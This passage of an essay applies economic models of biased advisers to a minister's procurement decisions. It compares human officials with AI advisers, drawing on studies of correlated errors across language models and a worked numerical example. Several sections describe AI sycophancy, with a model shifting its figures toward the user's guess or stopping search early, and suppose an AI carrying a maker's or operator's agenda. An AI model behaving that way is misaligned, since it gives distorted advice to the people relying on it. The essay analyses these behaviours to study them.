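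Most of the harm comes from the information the minister loses, not from the slant. If she spent whatever the chief asked for, he would have no reason to be vague, and she would overspend by 50 million every time. Her loss would be 0.0025, less than a sixth of what it is when she guards against him. Even with an agenda of 250 million, her loss from obeying him would be 0.063, less than the 0.083 from hearing nothing. But he would have to believe that she would never trim his request, and few ministers could convince an official of that.

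The table gives the best results the model allows. The model also allows a worse outcome, in which the minister ignores everything the chief says, so the chief has no reason to say anything meaningful. The model assumes that the chief already knows the right sum. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei 2015) studies a version in which the adviser has to pay to find things out. The adviser then passes on everything she learns, because she won't pay for detail that the principal would not believe. The principal still gets coarse advice, but the adviser knows no more than the principal does and isn't hiding anything.

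An AI adviser with no agenda could give the minister the exact figure. In this example, that would be worth at most 0.016, the whole loss that the chief's agenda causes.

### When rivals advise the same principal

A minister seldom hears from only one adviser, and the others may have opposing agendas. Lu (2017) extended Crawford and Sobel's model to several advisers whose own information may be slightly wrong. Together, the advisers still can't convey the whole truth, but a decision-maker does better by consulting advisers whose agendas are small and opposed.

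Opposed advisers are more useful still if they can prove what they say. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with research, begun by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981, on advisers who can withhold information but not lie. Much of a ministry's business is closer to the second case, because there are test reports and invoices, and anyone who forged them would lose their job.

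Suppose the vehicle has a test score from 1 to 10, which the chief can show or hide. If he hid every score from 1 to 5, the minister would take his silence to mean about 3, so the chief would do better to show a 4 or a 5. If he hid only 1 to 3, silence would mean about 2, and he would do better to show a 3. By the same reasoning, he ends up hiding only a 1, so his silence reveals that score too. One biased adviser is therefore enough for the minister to learn the score, provided the minister knows that it exists and which way the adviser leans.

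Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is sophisticated and well informed, because she will be suspicious when something is left out. If she is not, competition isn't generally sufficient. A minister who has never heard of a test can't be suspicious when nobody mentions it. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can make up for much of what she doesn't know. The deputy who wants to vindicate his general will bring her the bad test results, and the procurement chief will bring the good ones.

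Opposed agendas can also give advisers a reason to look for evidence. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, asked why organisations such as courts use partisans when they could pay one neutral person to investigate both sides. Suppose the minister will keep the vehicle on a small trial budget unless the evidence clearly favours continuing or cancelling, and she can reward an investigator only according to what she decides. If he finds strong evidence on both sides, she keeps the trial budget, just as she would if he had found nothing. If she rewards him for a clear decision, he stops once he has evidence for one side, because evidence for the other would cancel it out. If she rewards him when she keeps the trial budget, he has no reason to look at all.

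Two advocates solve the problem, because each gains when the minister decides his way and so looks for evidence for his own side. As Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017) point out in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, Dewatripont and Tirole let the decision-maker promise payments that depend on the outcome, which a minister usually can't do. But the advisers' agendas may already reward them. The procurement chief keeps his 400 staff if the minister continues, and the deputy's patron wins an old argument if she cancels.

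An adviser can have a similar motive without standing to gain from the decision. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2009) modelled an adviser who wants the same outcome as the decision-maker but starts with a different opinion about the facts. Suppose a test of the vehicle gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time. The minister thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the vehicle works, and one of her officials thinks there is an 80 per cent chance. A good result would raise her estimate to 80 per cent, and a bad one would lower it to 20. The official expects a good result 68 per cent of the time, so he expects the test to move her estimate to about 61 per cent on average. This gives him a reason to run the test that an official who shared her opinion would not have, because that official would expect her estimate to stay at 50 per cent on average.

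Che and Kartik call this the persuasion motive. They also describe a motive to avoid prejudice. If the official brings the minister nothing, she may suspect that he is hiding an unfavorable result, so he wants to have something to show her. The disadvantage is that he will hide unfavorable results when he can. The more an adviser disagrees with the principal, the harder he searches and the less he reveals. Che and Kartik concluded that a principal who can choose among advisers with many different opinions should still pick one who disagrees with her somewhat.

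This is an argument against yes men in general. An official who adopts the minister's opinion does not hope to change it, so he has no reason to look for evidence that might. A language model searches because somebody has asked it to, so it may not need this motive. But a sycophantic model might stop searching sooner when the evidence it has found supports the minister. Researchers could test for that by counting how many sources a model consults before agreeing and before disagreeing.

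Kartik and colleagues found that biased experts may each search less for evidence when others are also searching, because each can expect the others' findings to influence the decision-maker anyway. In some cases the decision-maker learns more from one biased expert than from two opposed ones.

The American political scientist Alexander George (1972), in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, wanted presidents to organise rivalry of this kind deliberately. In his system, which he called multiple advocacy, the president has to do three things:

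- make sure that somebody argues for each option worth considering;
- give weaker advocates the staff, information or access they need to compete;
- watch for breakdowns in the process and correct them before they affect his choice.

The Air Force and the CIA also argued over the U-2 flights, but nobody was managing that argument. *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* distinguishes multiple advocacy from unregulated bureaucratic politics by whether someone manages the argument. An official with a large staff and easy access to the president can win an unmanaged argument regardless of the merits.

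In a reply to a critic, George listed the American debate over Indochina in 1954, a plan for a shared NATO nuclear force, and the Cuban missile crisis as cases where multiple advocacy had been useful. The missile crisis is a mixed example. Kennedy's advisers argued for days about an air strike, but both sides wrongly believed that the missiles could be moved quickly, so their arguments could not correct the mistake.

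The system also depends on whoever manages it. Moens (1990), in *Foreign Policy Under Carter*, studied four episodes, including the fall of the Shah of Iran, and argued that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, went from brokering other people's views to advocating his own. A language model might do better than an official in this role, since checking that every option has a spokesman offers no obvious reward for taking sides.

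A principal could also ask a model to play all the advocates, with one session arguing for the vehicle and another against it. This resembles devil's advocacy, in which someone argues against the prevailing view without necessarily believing the argument. *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making*, a review of three decades of research, found that devil's advocacy helps somewhat against conformity but is difficult to carry out well. The two sessions would also share the model's errors, whereas Schub found that officials from different departments know different things.

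### Asking several models instead

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved his jury theorem, under which the majority of a panel becomes more reliable as the panel grows, if every adviser is right more often than wrong and their mistakes are independent. For example, if 14 such advisers are each right 70 per cent of the time and a coin toss settles ties, the majority is right about 94 per cent of the time.

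Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated that with 20 independent advisers who are each right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers dissent about 61 per cent of the time. So a minister shouldn't conclude that something has gone wrong when her advisers split. She should worry more about unanimity if the advisers tend to make the same mistakes, because she can't tell from their agreement whether they are right.

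Language models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For every pair of models, they looked only at the questions both got wrong, since two good models will naturally agree on right answers. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent.

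Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company made more similar mistakes. More accurate models did too, even after the researchers controlled for shared makers and designs. A minister is therefore most likely to consult the models whose errors overlap most.

A standard formula from survey statistics converts this overlap into a number of independent advisers. If *n* advisers' errors have an average correlation of *φ*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, they are worth

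*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*φ*)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli counted the majority verdict of 100 people as correct. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation no number of models could be worth more than 2.6.

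All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas nine independent advisers would be expected to all fail on less than one. When the models were unanimous, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time. Choosing models from different companies helped little, and each of the three pairs with the most similar errors combined models from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

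Kohli estimated that ten people doing the same task would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges. This suggests that people's errors overlap less than models' do, but the test favours people. A majority of them decided which answers were correct, so a model that read an ambiguous sentence in a defensible but unusual way was marked wrong.

Other studies also find that models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A vote among 15 models got 84.3 per cent of the questions right, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent, but the vote had no way to identify which one. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that five models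 sorting software were equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones.

Better ways of combining the answers may recover some of the loss. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports that weights learned from the pattern of the models' errors improve on a simple average, because some models are right where others go wrong. Kohli tried several weighting schemes and found that the stable ones closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and independent advisers. The best of these doesn't need to know the right answers, but it must estimate each model's error rates from its answers to many questions, and a minister deciding on one vehicle has only one. Consulting one model repeatedly is probably worse than consulting several. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that averaging one person's repeated estimates helps less than averaging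 different people's, and treats a group made up of a single model as equivalent to one person estimating repeatedly.

All these tasks had a limited set of answers. Policy advice is more open, and the best-known evidence on open questions is more doubtful. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. Answers from different models were 71 to 82 per cent similar on average. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, nearly all seemed to compare it to either a river or a weaver. Jiang and colleagues warned that combining models may not produce real diversity.

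Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, concluded that those results don't establish the claim. Any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so 20 to 32 per cent of pairs that expressed different ideas still passed the threshold Jiang and colleagues used for near-repetition. The original comparison also included no human answers, so it can't show whether people's answers would have been more varied. But some effect remained, since the original pairs passed the threshold two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own test on a newer set of models, 80 per cent of the answers compared time to a river.

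They also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. A minister who wants a range of options should therefore ask a model for one, rather than rely on asking three companies' models the same question.

The leaderboard and sentence tests used questions that stated no opinion. If the minister tells several models that the vehicle is vital to the army, their tendency to agree with the user shifts all their answers in the same direction, and their errors are likely to overlap even more.

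### A worked comparison

The comparison below puts an agenda and the pressure to please into one formula. It is an illustration that doesn't come from a published study, and all its numbers are invented.

The minister wants to know what it will cost to fix the vehicle's gearbox, and she already has a guess. Each adviser knows the true cost apart from some random error, and gives her a figure in millions:

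*advice* = *truth* + *b* + *k* × (*guess* − *truth*) + *random error*.

Here *b* is the adviser's agenda, as it was in Crawford and Sobel's model. The number *k* measures pressure to please. At 0 the adviser ignores her guess, and at 1 he repeats it. Call the size of her own error *D*, the distance between her guess and the truth. If the agenda is as likely to pull away from her mistake as towards it, the advice has an average squared error of

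*b*² + *k*²*D*²,

plus the same amount of random error for every adviser, which therefore doesn't affect the comparison.

Suppose the official has an agenda of 10 million and moves 30 per cent of the way towards the minister's guess, while the AI adviser has no agenda and moves 50 per cent of the way. If the guess is *D* million from the truth, the official's squared error is 100 + 0.09*D*² and the AI's is 0.25*D*². These are equal when 0.16*D*² is 100, so the AI gives better advice only when the minister's guess is within 25 million of the truth.

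| Minister's error (*D*) | No adviser | One official | Four officials, averaged | AI told her guess | AI not told her guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 100 | 109 | 34 | 25 | 0 |
| 25 million | 625 | 156 | 81 | 156 | 0 |
| 40 million | 1,600 | 244 | 169 | 400 | 0 |

An agenda does the same harm however much the minister knows, while the harm from flattery grows with the square of her own mistake. When she is wrong by 10 million, the official's advice is slightly worse than her own guess. The AI always improves on her guess, because it moves her halfway to the truth. But when she is wrong by 40 million, the AI still leaves her wrong by 20 million, and the official does better on average.

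This is a problem for the principal because she doesn't know *D*, and if she did, she would know the answer. But she often knows whether she has studied a subject or only formed a strong opinion about it, and the AI's weakness matters most in the second case.

The column for four officials assumes that their agendas are independent. Averaging their advice then divides the agenda term by four, from 100 to 25, and the AI is better only when the minister's guess is within 12.5 million of the truth. Averaging doesn't reduce the error from the officials' wish to please, because all four lean towards the minister's guess. For the same reason, four AI advisers who had all heard the guess would do no better than one.

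The last column shows what happens if the minister doesn't reveal her view, for instance by asking a neutral question. The AI's *k* term disappears, leaving only its random error, so its advice is more accurate than the official's however large her own error is. Hiding her view from the official would remove his *k* term too, but his agenda would remain, and he may well have heard her opinion already.

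### Which assumptions decide the result

The formula assumes that an agenda is equally likely to push with the minister's mistake or against it, but the two cases produce very different errors. Suppose the gearbox will cost 200 million and she guesses 240. An official with an agenda of 10 million in the same direction as her mistake tells her 222, a squared error of 484. An official with the opposite agenda tells her 202, a squared error of 4. The AI tells her 220, a squared error of 400. If she fills her office with people who lean as she does, the officials' average squared error of 244 understates how wrong their advice will be.

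Officials' agendas may also not be independent. Four people from the procurement directorate share one agenda, so averaging their figures leaves the bias at 100. Officials from different departments may still share a fear of blame, which pushes them all towards caution. George's first rule, that each option must have an advocate, can be read as a way of keeping agendas different enough to offset one another.

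Random error affects the comparison once the minister averages several advisers. Suppose it adds 100 to every adviser's squared error. Averaging four officials whose random errors are independent reduces that to 25, so their total is 50 + 0.09*D*², lower than the single AI's 100 + 0.25*D*² at every value of *D*. Averaging four models helps less, because their errors overlap. At the correlation Kohli measured, their random error falls only to about 54, and the four officials still have a slightly lower total error even when the minister's guess is exactly right. Real officials share some errors as well, and a modest overlap would give the models the lower total again when her guess is close.

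The minister could also correct for a known slant. If the official always added 10 million, she could subtract it, and his advice would be better than the advice of the AI that knew her guess. But he would soon notice and start to inflate his figures further or become vague, as in Crawford and Sobel's model. The formula leaves out this response.

Flattery might be easier to correct for than an agenda if she knew *k*. If the AI always moved exactly halfway towards her guess, she could double its figure and subtract her own. With an AI figure of 220 and a guess of 240, she would get 200, the truth. Nothing would prompt a language model to adjust its figures in response to this correction. But she doesn't know *k*, which varies with the model, the subject and how forcefully she puts her view. Doubling the figure also doubles its random error.

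Some models may occasionally repeat the minister's guess instead of always moving partway towards it. A model that repeats the guess in one session out of four, and gives the true figure in the other three, has the same average squared error of 0.25*D*² as a model that always goes halfway. But if the minister asks the first model ten times and takes the most common answer, she will usually get the truth, while the second will give her the same wrong figure each time.

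The result depends heavily on the two values of *k*. An official who fears for his job may be more eager to please than the strangers in the experiments on sycophancy. If his *k* were 0.4, the AI would be better whenever the minister was within 33 million of the truth. If it were 0.5, the AI would always be better, because it would flatter no more than the official and have no agenda. If the official's *k* stayed at 0.3 and the AI's were 0.7, the AI would be better only when the minister was within 16 million of the truth.

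Finally, the AI may have an agenda too, through its maker, its operator or the documents it reads. The threshold for *D* then becomes the square root of

(*b*(human)² − *b*(AI)²) / (*k*(AI)² − *k*(human)²).

With the original values of *k* and an official's agenda of 10 million, it shrinks quickly:

| AI's agenda | AI told her guess is better than one official when *D* is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25 million |
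| 6 million | 20 million |
| 8 million | 15 million |
| 10 million or more | Never |

Hiding her guess doesn't remove an agenda of this kind. Averaging several sessions, or several officials' copies of the same assistant, doesn't remove it either, because they all share it. An AI with an agenda of 6 million that hasn't heard her guess has a squared error of 36, however wrong she is. Four officials with independent agendas who have heard her guess have a squared error of 25 + 0.09*D*², where *D* is the distance between her guess and the truth in millions. The officials give better advice when her guess is within about 11 million of the truth, and the AI does when it is further away, which reverses the earlier pattern.
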